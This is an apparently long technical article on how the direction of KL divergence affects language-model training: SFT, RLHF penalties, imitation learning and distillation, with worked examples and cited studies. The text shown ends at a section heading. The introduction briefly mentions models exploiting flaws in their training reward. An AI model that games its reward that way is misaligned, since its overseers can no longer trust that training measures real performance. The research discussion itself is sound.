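# Forward and reverse KL divergence in AI alignment training: effects on hedging, hallucination, diversity and reward hacking

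## The two directions of KL divergence and where training uses them

A language model assigns a probability to every response it could give to a prompt. Training changes those probabilities, usually to bring them closer to another distribution, such as that of human-written examples or a larger model's outputs. This requires a measure of how far apart the two distributions are. The most common choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler published in 1951.

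The KL divergence of A from B generally differs from that of B from A, so anyone who uses it has to choose which distribution goes first. The two choices are called forward KL and reverse KL. Roughly, forward KL penalizes a model for missing outputs that are likely under the target distribution, and reverse KL penalizes it for producing outputs that are unlikely under the target. According to a popular account of model behavior, forward KL therefore produces models that cover everything, including vague or wrong answers that lie between good ones, while reverse KL produces models that commit to an answer and lose variety.

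The account matters for AI alignment because KL terms appear in nearly all the methods that turn a raw language model into an assistant. Researchers have used the direction of the divergence to explain why models hallucinate (state falsehoods fluently), why they hedge, why their answers become more alike during training, and why they sometimes exploit flaws in their training reward. They disagree about how much it explains. Some defend reverse KL for its precision, while others want divergences closer to forward KL to preserve variety. Others think the choice of target distribution matters much more than the direction, and still others think the source of the training data matters most. The disagreement is hard to follow without the definitions, partly because different papers use the same name for different things.

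### Whose samples each direction averages over

Write p for the target distribution and π for the model under training, which reinforcement learning researchers call the policy. Over a discrete set of responses y, the two directions are:

Forward KL: KL(p || π) = Σ p(y) log( p(y) / π(y) )

Reverse KL: KL(π || p) = Σ π(y) log( π(y) / p(y) )

Neither can fall below zero, and each equals zero only when the two distributions are identical. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

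Both formulas compare the target's and the model's probabilities for each response, but they weight the responses differently. Forward KL averages over the target's samples, so responses count more if the target produces them often. Reverse KL averages over the model's own samples. Lambert (2026) treats this as the key difference between them in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and most of their other differences follow from it.

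When the target often gives a response that the model almost never gives, forward KL weights that response heavily and the ratio p/π inside the logarithm is huge, so the whole sum goes to infinity as π(y) goes to zero. In reverse KL, the same response has a weight near zero and adds almost nothing. When the model gives a response that the target never would, reverse KL is infinite, because π(y) is positive and p(y) is zero, while the response's term in forward KL vanishes. Forward KL still penalizes this mistake indirectly, because probabilities sum to one and any probability the model puts on a bad response is taken from good ones, but the penalty is mild.

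A small example shows how much the two divergences can differ. Suppose a question has two good answers, A and B, and one bad one, C. The target gives A and B a probability of 0.495 each and C 0.01. One model gives A 0.98 and B and C 0.01 each. Another gives each answer one third.

| Model | Forward KL (nats) | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Committed to A | 1.59 | 0.63 |
| Spread evenly over A, B and C | 0.36 | 0.91 |

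The even spread is much closer to the target under forward KL, even though it gives the bad answer a third of the time. The committed model is closer under reverse KL, even though it almost never gives one of the two good answers. Both rankings are valid. Which model is preferable depends on what it will be used for, and much of the debate about divergences is really about the intended use.

### Names that do not agree

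By convention, forward KL has the target distribution first. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) takes this convention from Kevin Murphy's 2012 machine learning textbook, and Lambert also uses it when comparing training methods. Other names come from older work on approximate inference, which aims to replace an intractable distribution with a simple one. *Divergence measures and message passing* (Minka, 2005) calls forward KL "inclusive" and reverse KL "exclusive". Information geometry uses "M-projection" for forward and "I-projection" for reverse. Forward KL is also called "mass-covering", and reverse KL is called "zero-forcing" or "mode-seeking", where a mode is a peak of the distribution. These last labels describe tendencies that hold under certain conditions, so they make poor definitions.

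The word "reverse" can confuse readers because in pure mathematics it only means that the arguments are swapped. *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) first defines KL for two unlabeled distributions, p₁ and p₂, and calls KL(p₂ || p₁) the reverse. It later substitutes the model for p₁ and the target for p₂, so KL(p₂ || p₁) becomes KL(target || model), which its table correctly lists as forward KL. Both uses are correct, but someone who copies the formula from one page and the label from another will get the opposite objective. It is safer to check which distribution the average is taken over than to rely on the label.

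### One bell curve and two peaks

The standard example of mass-covering and mode-seeking behavior is fitting a simple distribution to a complicated one. The target is an equal mixture of two normal distributions with means −3 and 3, each with variance 1, so it has two well-separated peaks with very little probability between them. The model is a single normal distribution whose mean m and standard deviation s are free.

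For forward KL the answer comes out exactly. Up to a constant, the divergence is

log s + (average over the target of (y − m)²) / (2s²)

and this is smallest when m equals the target's mean and s² equals the target's variance. The mean is 0. The variance is 1 from the width of each peak plus 9 from the distance of each peak to the center, 10 in all. So the best fit by forward KL is N(0, 10), a broad hump whose highest point lies exactly where the target has a trough. About 25% of its samples fall between −1 and 1. The target puts about 2% there.

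Reverse KL has no such simple formula here. If the model is N(3, 1), matching the right-hand peak, nearly all its samples land where the target density is half the model's, because the other half of the target's mass is around −3. The log ratio there is therefore log 2, and the divergence is about 0.69 nats. The optimum is very near this point or its mirror image at −3. The two are equally good, so which one the optimizer reaches depends on where it starts.

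| Fitted curve | Forward KL (nats) | Reverse KL (nats) | Samples between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| N(0, 10), the broad hump | 0.46 | 0.94 | 25% |
| N(3, 1), one peak | 8.31 | 0.69 | 2% |

In the table, losing an entire peak gives a forward KL of 8.31 nats but a reverse KL of only 0.69. In general, a model that reproduces one well-separated peak perfectly and drops the rest has a reverse KL of log(1/w), where w is the share of the target's mass in that peak. Keeping one of ten equal peaks therefore gives a reverse KL of log 10, or 2.3 nats. Reverse KL does penalize lost variety, but the penalty grows slowly as more peaks are lost. The broad hump has the opposite problem, because a quarter of its output is a blend of the two peaks that the target hardly ever produces. Many people interpret that quarter as hedging and hallucination.

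The two directions favor different fits only when the model cannot match the target exactly, a condition that popular accounts tend to omit. A single bell curve cannot fit two peaks, so some error is unavoidable, and the choice of divergence determines which error the model makes. With two bell curves, the model can match the target, and both directions reach zero there. Go and colleagues state more generally that if the family of available models contains the target, every divergence has its minimum there, and that the best fit can depend on the divergence only when the family leaves the target out. Part of the dispute is whether a large language model, which is flexible enough to fit both peaks, resembles the single curve at all.

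### The wider family

Forward and reverse KL are two members of a large family, the f-divergences, and several proposals for training language models use other members. To build one, choose a convex function f with f(1) = 0, which mathematicians call the generator. Then take the ratio t = π(y)/p(y) of the model's probability to the target's, apply f to it, and average over the target:

D_f(π || p) = Σ p(y) f( π(y) / p(y) )

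with an extra term for any responses that the target never gives. When the distributions agree, t is 1 everywhere and the divergence is zero. When they disagree, convexity keeps it from going negative: the average of t under the target is 1, and for a convex function the average of f(t) is at least f of the average.

Setting f(t) = −log t gives forward KL, and f(t) = t log t gives reverse KL. The table also lists some related divergences and shows how each behaves under the two kinds of total failure.

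| Divergence | Generator f(t) | Model gives zero where the target has mass | Model has mass where the target gives zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | −log t | infinite | finite |
| Reverse KL | t log t | finite | infinite |
| Jensen–Shannon | ½ [ t log t − (t + 1) log((t + 1)/2) ] | finite | finite |
| Total variation | ½ × absolute value of (t − 1) | finite | finite |
| Chi-squared | (t − 1)² | finite | infinite |

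Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two and takes the mean of the resulting KL divergences. The average is always at least half of each distribution, so no ratio inside the logarithms can exceed 2, and the divergence never exceeds log 2. It is also symmetric, which makes it a natural compromise between the two KL directions. Go and colleagues leave out the factor of one half, so their values are twice as large.

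Chi-squared divergence, in the order shown, resembles reverse KL in heavily penalizing responses that the model makes much more likely than the target does, but its penalty grows much faster. If the model makes a response 100 times as likely as the target does, the generator of reverse KL is about 460 and that of chi-squared is about 9,800. Swapping the arguments gives another chi-squared divergence, which grows without bound as the model's probability for a response the target produces approaches zero.

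The alpha-divergences join these points into a line. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, a paper on training models to prove theorems, use the generator

f(t) = ( t^α − αt − (1 − α) ) / ( α(α − 1) )

As α approaches 0, the α-divergence becomes forward KL, and as α approaches 1, it becomes reverse KL. At α = ½ it is a multiple of the squared Hellinger distance, another symmetric measure. For any α strictly between 0 and 1, the penalty for both kinds of total failure is finite. Beyond reverse KL, at α = 2, it equals half the chi-squared divergence listed in the table. The family is attractive in experiments because α can be varied continuously.

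Papers differ on which end of the α scale is forward KL. Kruszewski and colleagues write the policy first and the target second, which puts forward KL at α = 0 and reverse KL at α = 1. Writing the target first swaps the two, so a paper that reports its best results "at α = 0.9" may mean nearly reverse KL or nearly forward KL. Papers can also use different generators for the same divergence. For forward KL, Kruszewski and colleagues list −log t + t − 1, while Go and colleagues list −log t. The two give the same divergence because the average of t − 1 under the target is zero.

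### What training can sample and what it can score

A training method could in principle use either direction, but engineers tend to choose based on what they have available. The obvious way to estimate forward KL requires samples from the target distribution. Estimating reverse KL requires samples from the model, which are always available, and the probability the target assigns to each one, at least up to a constant factor.

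Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the plainest case. It shows the model example responses and raises the probability of each one. The people who write the examples are a distribution one can sample from but not score, since nobody can state the probability with which human writers would have produced some arbitrary text. Splitting the logarithm in the forward KL from the data to the model gives

KL(data || π) = Σ data(y) log data(y) − Σ data(y) log π(y)

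The first sum is the negative of the data's entropy, a measure of how spread out the data is. It contains no π, so training cannot change it. The remaining term, −Σ data(y) log π(y), is the cross-entropy, or average negative log-probability of the examples, which is the SFT loss. Minimizing the SFT loss is therefore equivalent to minimizing forward KL, and the gradients are the same. Lambert gives this derivation, as does *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models forget old skills during training. Pretraining on web text, which also raises the probability of recorded text, has the same form.

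So anyone who fine-tunes on examples is using forward KL, usually without having chosen it. Strictly, the target is the empirical distribution of the training set, which often has a single response for each prompt. It can be described as having several peaks only because the model treats similar prompts alike, so it is in effect trained on many different answers to nearly the same question.

Distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher model, can use either direction of KL because the teacher can both generate text and compute the probability of any text. Forward KL suits fine-tuning the student on responses sampled from the teacher, while for reverse KL the student generates the responses and the teacher's probabilities are used to score them.

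Some methods that look like reinforcement learning actually minimize forward KL. Several popular methods sample many responses, keep those with a high reward, and fine-tune on them. GX-Chen and colleagues interpret the filtering as approximating a target distribution with most of its mass on high-reward responses, so that fine-tuning minimizes forward KL to that target. Kruszewski and colleagues classify rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the simplest of these methods, in the same way.

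It would be wrong to conclude that forward KL requires somebody else's samples. The formula is an average over the target, but one can compute an average over one distribution from samples of another by reweighting them. Go and colleagues use this to write the gradient of every f-divergence as an average over the model's own samples. Each sampled response gets a pseudo-reward, and training raises or lowers its probability accordingly. Leaving out constants, the pseudo-rewards are:

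Forward KL: p(y) / π(y)

Reverse KL: log( p(y) / π(y) )

These two expressions perhaps show most clearly what each direction does during training. Suppose the model samples a response that the target gives 100 times as often as the model does. Its pseudo-reward is 100 under forward KL and 4.6 under reverse KL. If the target never gives the sampled response, the pseudo-reward under forward KL is 0. Subtracting the average, a routine way to reduce noise without biasing the gradient, turns this into −1, a modest push downward. Under reverse KL, the pseudo-reward is minus infinity. Forward KL therefore responds strongly to omissions and weakly to errors, while reverse KL does the opposite. The formulas also show that the direction of a divergence and the source of the training samples can vary separately, which matters to those who think the source is the real cause of the effects people attribute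 to the direction.

### How a reward and a penalty make a target

The stated goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is to maximize a score, not to match a target distribution. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and training then adjusts the policy to score well on the reward model. A newer variant, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), has the same stated goal but replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as whether the final answer to a math problem is correct.

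Taken literally, this goal has an ugly solution. The policy with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the single best-scoring response, or shares it among several if they tie. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that neither a perfect reward nor perfect exploration would help, because the objective places no value on keeping a spread of responses. Engineers therefore add a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model, which is normally the model as it stood before this stage of training. With r(y) for the reward, ref(y) for the reference model's probability, E_π for an average over the policy's samples, and β for the weight of the penalty, the objective to maximize is

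J(π) = E_π[ r(y) ] − β KL(π || ref)

Written out, the penalty is also an average over the policy's samples, so the two terms fit under one expectation:

J(π) = E_π[ r(y) − β log π(y) + β log ref(y) ]

Taking out a factor of −β and moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

J(π) = −β E_π[ log π(y) − log( ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) ) ]

The expression ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) is almost a probability distribution, except that it does not sum to one. Let Z be its sum over all responses, and define

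p(y) = ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Substituting this into the previous line leaves

J(π) = −β KL(π || p) + β log Z

Because Z does not depend on the policy, maximizing the reward with its penalty is the same as minimizing the reverse KL to p, and the best possible policy is p itself. We can call p the tilted target, since it is the reference model tilted toward responses with a high reward.

This identity holds for every policy throughout training, not just the final one. The gradient of J is exactly −β times the gradient of the reverse KL, so each training step on the penalized reward is also a step toward the tilted target. The identity is older than language models and comes from control as inference, a line of work that recasts decision problems as statistical inference. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates it for AI agents, using whole trajectories instead of single responses.

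Suppose a reference model answers a question correctly 10% of the time, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. With β = 1, the correct answer has a weight of 0.1 × e, or about 0.27, against 0.9 for the wrong one, so the tilted target gives it a probability of 23%. Lowering β to 0.1 weakens the penalty and makes the tilt steeper. The factor e becomes e¹⁰, about 22,000, and the probability of a correct answer rises above 99.9%.

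Korbak and colleagues interpret the algebra as Bayesian inference, with the reference model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and the tilted target as the posterior. On this reading, alignment has two separate steps, defining a distribution that describes the desired behavior and then getting a model to approximate it. Either step can fail alone, so a model may behave badly because its target is bad or because it approximates a good target poorly. The direction of the divergence is part of the approximation step. Separating the steps seems right, and it is more useful than the slogans about mode-seeking because it helps locate the cause of bad behavior.

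### A distance to a target or a penalty for leaving a reference

This objective involves two different reverse KLs. KL(π || ref) is a penalty on how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and it works against the reward. KL(π || p) is the policy's distance from a target that already includes the reward. Korbak and colleagues note that these are different divergences, but the literature often fails to distinguish them, and "RLHF uses reverse KL" is true in both senses. A perfectly trained policy has zero distance to its target, but its penalty may still be large.

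With a reverse-KL penalty the looseness does little harm, because the penalty in one direction implies a distance in the same direction. With a forward-KL penalty it does a lot. Put KL(ref || π) into the objective in place of KL(π || ref), and one might expect training to minimize a forward KL to the tilted target. GX-Chen and colleagues show that it does not. For a general reward, the gradient of the new objective is not a forward-KL gradient toward any fixed distribution at all. The best policy changes as well. When the reference model already gives some probability to responses with the highest reward, that policy is

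β ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a constant, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities sum to one. In the tilted target the probability of a response grows exponentially with its reward. Here it grows as one over the distance to a ceiling.

The earlier example, in which the reference model is right 10% of the time, shows how this affects the best policy's probability of answering correctly.

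| β | Penalty KL(π \|\| ref), reverse | Penalty KL(ref \|\| π), forward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 32% |
| 0.25 | 86% | 78% |
| 0.1 | 99.96% | 91% |

At β = 0.1, the forward penalty still leaves 9% of the probability on a wrong answer that earns no reward. The reference model gives that answer 90% of the time, and KL(ref || π) rises without limit as the policy's probability of giving it approaches zero. The reverse penalty for dropping the answer completely is log 10, or 2.3 nats, which amounts to 0.23 units of reward at this β, much less than the reward gained by answering correctly. With a strong penalty, the forward version allows the larger move. Which penalty is more restrictive therefore depends on β, and a comparison at one value is a poor guide to others.

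The forward penalty also doesn't directly penalize responses that the reference model never gives, because it is an average over the reference model's samples. If such a response has a higher reward than anything the reference does give, GX-Chen and colleagues find that the best policy under the forward penalty can move probability to it. Language models rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, but they assign tiny probabilities to a great many responses, for which the direct penalty is almost zero. Lambert describes the reverse penalty as large when the policy assigns substantial probability where the reference model assigns little.

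A paper that reports results for "forward KL" may have trained toward a target in the forward direction, as SFT does, or kept a reward and changed the penalty to forward KL. The two approaches have different best policies. The code may also optimize a different divergence from the one the paper names, because engineers estimate the penalty from samples and their choice of estimator affects which divergence the gradient follows. GX-Chen and colleagues cite work by Yunhao Tang and Rémi Munos on this problem, and observe that GRPO, a widely used algorithm for training reasoning models, may have accidentally estimated the forward KL instead of the intended reverse KL.

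## Imitation learning: covering every demonstration or committing to one behavior

One of the oldest arguments for mode-seeking training comes from imitation learning, in which a machine such as a robot arm or a self-driving car learns a task from recordings of an expert doing it, without any reward. At each moment the machine observes a state, such as a camera image, and takes an action, such as turning the wheel. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state.

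### The expert who passes on both sides

The simplest method is behavior cloning, which raises the probability of the action the expert took in each recorded state. It minimizes

E_expert states[ KL( expert(a | s) || π(a | s) ) ]

where s is the state and a the action. Like the SFT loss, this is a forward KL. Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, show that it is also the forward KL between whole trajectories, meaning complete sequences of states and actions. The probability of a trajectory is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. The environment is the same for expert and learner, so its terms cancel in the ratio and only the action probabilities remain.

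Their main example is a racing driver who steers around an obstacle, sometimes to the left and sometimes to the right. Suppose the two are equally common, with steering angles of −1 and +1. The learner can only output a normal distribution of fixed width, so maximizing the likelihood of the recordings means minimizing the squared error of its mean. Steering straight ahead is off by 1 on every recording, for an average squared error of 1. Always steering right is off by 0 on half of them and by 2 on the other half, for an average of 2. Training therefore sets the mean to straight ahead, and the car hits the obstacle.

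The learner hedges by averaging two good actions into one that the expert never takes, much as the single bell curve averaged the two peaks it was fitted to. Reverse KL ranks the options in the opposite order. If the expert's angles and the learner's both vary with a standard deviation of 0.2, the forward KL is 11.8 nats for driving straight and 24.3 for always going right, while the reverse KL is 9.1 for driving straight and 0.69 for always going right.

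When no available policy can match the expert, Ke and colleagues see the choice as one between kinds of failure. They prefer a learner that always passes the obstacle on the right, because its trajectories at least resemble ones the expert has driven. Their argument assumes that one way around the obstacle is enough, which is plainly true for a car.

### Testing the choice on small problems

Ke and colleagues criticized not only behavior cloning but also generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016. GAIL alternates between two training steps. It trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's state-action pairs from the learner's, then trains the learner in the environment, rewarding it for pairs that the classifier labels as the expert's. With a perfect classifier, this minimizes the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the expert's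 and the learner's distributions of state-action pairs, apart from a bonus for keeping the policy's actions varied.

To compare the divergences exactly, Ke and colleagues built a problem with one state and three actions, a, b and c. The expert chooses a and b equally often and never chooses c. The learner must either always choose a, always choose b, or use a mixture that, in their main setting, chooses a and b 28% of the time each and c 44%.

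| Policy | Forward KL (nats) | Jensen–Shannon (nats) | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always a | infinite | 0.22 | 0.69 |
| 28% a, 28% b, 44% c | 0.58 | 0.18 | infinite |

Forward KL and Jensen–Shannon both select the mixture, which takes the wrong action almost half the time, while reverse KL selects a policy that never takes it. Jensen–Shannon only narrowly favors the mixture, and would switch to "always a" if the mixture's share of c rose above one half. Ke and colleagues found the same pattern in a three-by-three grid with an undesirable center square, which the expert avoids by going around either side. They enumerated every policy and found that the best one by reverse KL kept to one side, while the best by forward KL and Jensen–Shannon went up the middle.

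These examples demonstrate the principle clearly, but their results depend heavily on which policies are available. In the three-action problem, no available policy chooses a half the time and b the other half. If one did, all three divergences would be zero for that policy.

The larger experiments are weaker evidence for the principle. Ke and colleagues compared reverse KL with GAIL on six simulated robots. Reverse KL reached higher returns on three (Ant, Hopper and HalfCheetah) and similar returns on the others. But the experts were trained policies with a single way of moving, so the higher returns can't have come from choosing one mode instead of averaging several. Both methods also kept getting stuck until the researchers added some of the true reward, with a weight of 0.2.

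### Direction against visited states

GAIL and similar adversarial methods had outperformed behavior cloning by wide margins, especially with few demonstrations. One possible reason was that their divergences are less mass-covering. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019) points out that the methods also differ in what they match. Behavior cloning matches the expert's actions in states the expert visited. The adversarial methods match the joint distribution of states and actions, so they also train the learner to visit the same states as the expert.

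Their framework, f-MAX, extends adversarial imitation to other f-divergences. They used it to show that AIRL, an existing method, minimizes the reverse KL between the learner's and expert's state-action distributions. They then built a forward-KL version, FAIRL, by changing only the reward. If h is the classifier's estimate of the log ratio of the expert's probability for a state-action pair to the learner's, AIRL's reward is h and FAIRL's is −h exp(h). FAIRL uses forward KL, as behavior cloning does, but also matches states, as AIRL does, so comparing the three methods can separate the effect of KL direction from that of state matching.

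They tested the methods on four simulated robots, with 4, 16 or 32 expert trajectories and three random seeds for each setting. These are the average returns when each policy takes its most likely action:

| Method | What it matches | HalfCheetah, 4 / 32 | Ant, 4 / 32 | Walker, 4 / 32 | Hopper, 4 / 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | actions, forward KL | −62 / 872 | 82 / 147 | 1,804 / 726 | 1,435 / 2,253 |
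| FAIRL | states and actions, forward KL | 7,924 / 8,302 | 6,607 / 6,365 | 4,297 / 4,807 | 3,379 / 3,428 |
| AIRL | states and actions, reverse KL | 8,043 / 8,347 | 6,024 / 5,984 | 3,979 / 4,433 | 3,393 / 3,425 |

On Ant with four demonstrations, FAIRL scored about 6,500 points higher than behavior cloning, though both use forward KL. AIRL, which uses reverse KL, scored about 600 points lower than FAIRL. These results show that nearly all of the advantage over behavior cloning came from matching the visited states. When the policies sampled their actions instead of acting deterministically, FAIRL had a higher average than AIRL in all twelve settings. But Ghasemipour and colleagues report that either method can beat the other with enough tuning, so this doesn't show that forward KL is better.

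They left the mode-seeking hypothesis open, because testing it would require experts with several distinct behaviors. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) still makes the obstacle argument, that averaging over modes can be dangerous, and adopts reverse KL for that reason.

### Small errors that add up

Visited states matter so much because a cloned policy trains only on states the expert visited but has to act in the states its own actions lead to. This causes compounding error, in which a small steering mistake takes the car slightly off the expert's path, where the policy has less training data and is more likely to make another mistake.

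In the worst case, a single mistake spoils every step after it. Suppose a policy that has made no mistakes so far has a 0.1% chance of making one at each step, and never recovers once it does. On average it loses about 5 steps out of 100, but about 370 out of 1,000, so it loses about 75 times as many steps on a task ten times as long. For small error rates, the loss grows with the square of the task's length, or horizon.

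DAgger, a method from 2011, addresses the cause of the problem. The learner acts, the expert gives the right action for each state the learner reaches, and the method adds these labels to the training data. If the expert could recover from any single mistake with little added loss, the upper bound on the learner's loss grows only in proportion to the horizon. With 32 demonstrations, AIRL and FAIRL came close to DAgger's performance in Ghasemipour and colleagues' tests, which fits the view that they work by fixing the same problem.

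This could look like a defect of forward KL, but Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that behavior cloning with the logarithmic loss is much better than its reputation. That loss is the negative log-probability of the expert's actions, which is the forward-KL loss. With n demonstrated trajectories, total rewards between 0 and R and a finite set Π of candidate policies, they bound the shortfall from a deterministic expert by a constant times

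R log|Π| / n

The horizon does not appear in the bound. But if every step can earn up to 1 point, R equals the horizon, and the loss in reward grows linearly with the horizon, as it does for DAgger in the favorable case. Older analyses bounded the error at a typical step and then multiplied by the horizon. Foster and colleagues instead analyze the probability of the whole trajectory, which the log loss fits because it sums over all the steps.

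The result requires that one of the candidate policies be the expert's and that the policy share its parameters across time steps, as a single neural network does. With a separate policy for every step, the quadratic growth returns. It can also return for experts who act at random, unless their mistakes are recoverable in roughly DAgger's sense. In experiments on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the loss did not grow with the horizon when rewards were on a common scale. Simplified tests on language generation gave less tidy results but mostly agreed. Foster and colleagues still expect learning from an expert's live corrections to help in practice, for reasons the theory does not yet capture.

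The obstacle example violates the first condition because a single bell curve cannot represent an expert who sometimes passes the obstacle on one side and sometimes on the other. The crash therefore does not contradict the theorem. Forward KL does badly in this example because the learner is too limited. Compounding error is a separate problem, and changing the direction of the divergence would not by itself fix it.

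### A penalty toward an overconfident clone

Reverse KL has its own failure, which also came to light in robotics. Engineers often have too few demonstrations to produce a good policy by cloning alone, so they clone them into a reference policy and then run reinforcement learning with a penalty, KL(π || ref), for deviating from it. RLHF uses the same form of penalty. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) found that this penalty can stop learning altogether.

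The reference in their study is a neural network that outputs the mean and variance of a normal distribution over actions. Training fits both to the demonstrations and does nothing to keep the variance sensible elsewhere. In states far from the demonstrations, where the network should be very unsure, its variance instead collapsed toward zero. For one-dimensional actions the penalty is

KL(π || ref) = log(σ_ref / σ) + ( σ² + (m − m_ref)² ) / (2σ_ref²) − ½

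where m and σ are the policy's mean and standard deviation, and m_ref and σ_ref are the reference's. Take means 0.5 apart and a policy with σ = 0.1. If σ_ref is also 0.1, the penalty is 12.5 nats. If σ_ref shrinks to 0.01, it is about 1,300. The gradient explodes as well, because the pull on a sampled action is proportional to its distance from m_ref divided by σ_ref². The policy feels an enormous force toward the reference's guess in exactly the states where that guess is worst.

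To isolate the cause, Rudner and colleagues fixed a reference policy's mean at a level that earned 60% of the best possible performance and changed only its variance. As the variance shrank, the KL term and the gradients grew, and returns fell or collapsed. Even smaller variances caused numerical overflow.

A minimum variance keeps the penalty finite but doesn't solve the problem, because the reference is still overconfident in unfamiliar states. The researchers solved it with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its data. On a task where a simulated hand opens a door, they gave several references the same mean and changed only how they computed the variance. The success rate peaked at 20% and then fell with the usual neural-network methods, but reached nearly 100% with the Gaussian process.

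The direction of the KL divergence does affect the size of this explosion. In the example above, forward KL is 14.3 nats instead of 1,300 because it divides the squared distance by the policy's variance rather than the reference's. Rudner and colleagues kept reverse KL and repaired the reference, which seems the better fix, since a forward penalty would still pull the policy toward a bad reference. Reverse KL penalizes actions to which the reference assigns low probability, which is useful only when that low probability reflects knowledge.

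### Learners that can go both ways

The obstacle example depends on a learner that can express only one action with some noise around it. Robotics has since moved to learners without this limit. *Flow-Based Single-Step Completion for Efficient and Expressive Policy Learning* (2025) describes several, including energy-based models, which score actions instead of predicting one, and networks that output a mixture of bell curves. The best known is the diffusion policy, which starts from random noise and refines it step by step into an action. Different starting noise can lead to the left or to the right, so the training objective doesn't have to be mode-seeking. *Coordinated Humanoid Manipulation with Choice Policies* (2025) avoids the slow refinement by using a network that outputs several actions with scores, and the robot carries out the highest-scoring one.

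In simulated city driving, *Diffusion-2BC* (2026) found that a basic diffusion policy could represent conflicting left and right decisions but behaved inconsistently when it had no route to follow. To address this, the paper adds an ordinary regression loss during training and still samples actions from the diffusion model at test time.

Surprisingly, the averaging problem rarely shows up on standard benchmarks. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) compared plain regression with flow models, which are closely related to diffusion models, on 28 robotics benchmarks, using the same network architectures for both. Regression should suffer from averaging, but it matched the flow models on most tasks and fell clearly behind only on a few that need high precision, such as inserting a part.

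They then checked directly for multiple modes. In Push-T, a robot pushes a T-shaped block and can go around it on either side. At the point of symmetry, all of the flow policy's sampled actions went to the same side. Replacing each action with the mean of 64 samples, which should cause many failures if the samples were split between the two sides, lowered success only from 97% to 95%. Success fell from 99% to 97% on a kitchen task and from 80% to 76% on a difficult tool-hanging task.

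Pan and colleagues attribute this to sparse data. Two demonstrations almost never contain exactly the same camera image, so the training data rarely pairs one observation with conflicting actions. The network can learn to go left from one image and right from a nearly identical one, and both are real paths. Averaging requires conflicting actions in states that the learner cannot tell apart, which is a narrower condition than disagreement among demonstrators.

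The same sparsity can reduce variety even without reverse KL. In *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies*, Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion policies on a synthetic task with four equally good kinds of action. When a dataset of 1,000 examples had one action per observation, the policy memorized it and produced only one of the four kinds. When the 1,000 examples were instead 100 actions for each of 10 observations, the policy spread evenly over all four. One action per observation was also enough with 100,000 examples, because the policy then generalized across neighboring observations.

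One experiment on a simulated truck-unloading task compared the usual recordings with a dataset of equal size that held ten actions for each recorded observation. The policy trained on the second dataset imitated the demonstrator more closely. It also did much better when the robot sampled ten candidate actions and used a simulator to pick the best, and the ordinary policy still did worse when given 100 candidates. The improvement came entirely from the data, since the loss function was unchanged, but collecting that data took about 30 times as much computing.

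### From steering angles to words

A language model is much closer to these flexible learners than to the bell curve. It gives a separate probability to every token, or word fragment, in its vocabulary. If half of its examples use "left" and half use "right", it can assign 50% to each, which minimizes forward KL. Sampling then produces one word or the other, never something halfway between, so the crash has no direct counterpart in a single token choice.

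Another version of the argument does apply to text. *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF* (2025) treats SFT as minimizing forward KL to the responses that people preferred, and RLHF as minimizing reverse KL to them. It argues that forward KL gives too much probability to the long tail of unlikely responses, while alignment needs only a subset of very good ones. A model could put probability on bad answers in this way without averaging two good ones. This is plausible for a model that cannot fit its data perfectly, but the robot experiments do not test it.

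One good behavior is also less likely to be enough for text. Pan and colleagues themselves note that a robot needs only one action that works, while people who generate text or images usually want samples that are diverse as well as good. Even for robots, the truck-unloading results show that variety becomes useful once a search procedure chooses among the samples.

The finding about visited states probably carries over best to language models. Here, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. SFT trains on text that people or other models wrote, whereas reinforcement learning trains on the model's own text. Switching from SFT to reinforcement learning therefore changes both the direction of the divergence and the visited states, as switching from behavior cloning to AIRL did. Robotics researchers learned that the direction had contributed very little only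 after testing a method that changed one without the other.

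## Distillation: the case for a student that concentrates on what the teacher prefers

In distillation the student is usually smaller than its teacher, because a small model is cheaper to run. The argument for reverse KL here resembles the one about the racing driver and the obstacle. A student too small to copy everything should copy the teacher's most likely behavior well and leave out the rest.

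*MiniLLM* (Gu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) argues for using reverse KL to distill language models. Researchers developed distillation largely on classifiers, which have so few labels that a small student can match the teacher's probabilities. Open-ended text has far more acceptable responses than a small student can represent. If forward KL pushes the student to cover them all, the student gives substantial probability to responses that the teacher would almost never produce. Reverse KL lets the student drop the rare variants and concentrate on being correct, which Gu and colleagues consider critical where people need truthful and reliable answers. *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) makes the same argument about single tokens and adds that forward KL can lead to hallucination.

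### MiniLLM: reverse KL over whole responses

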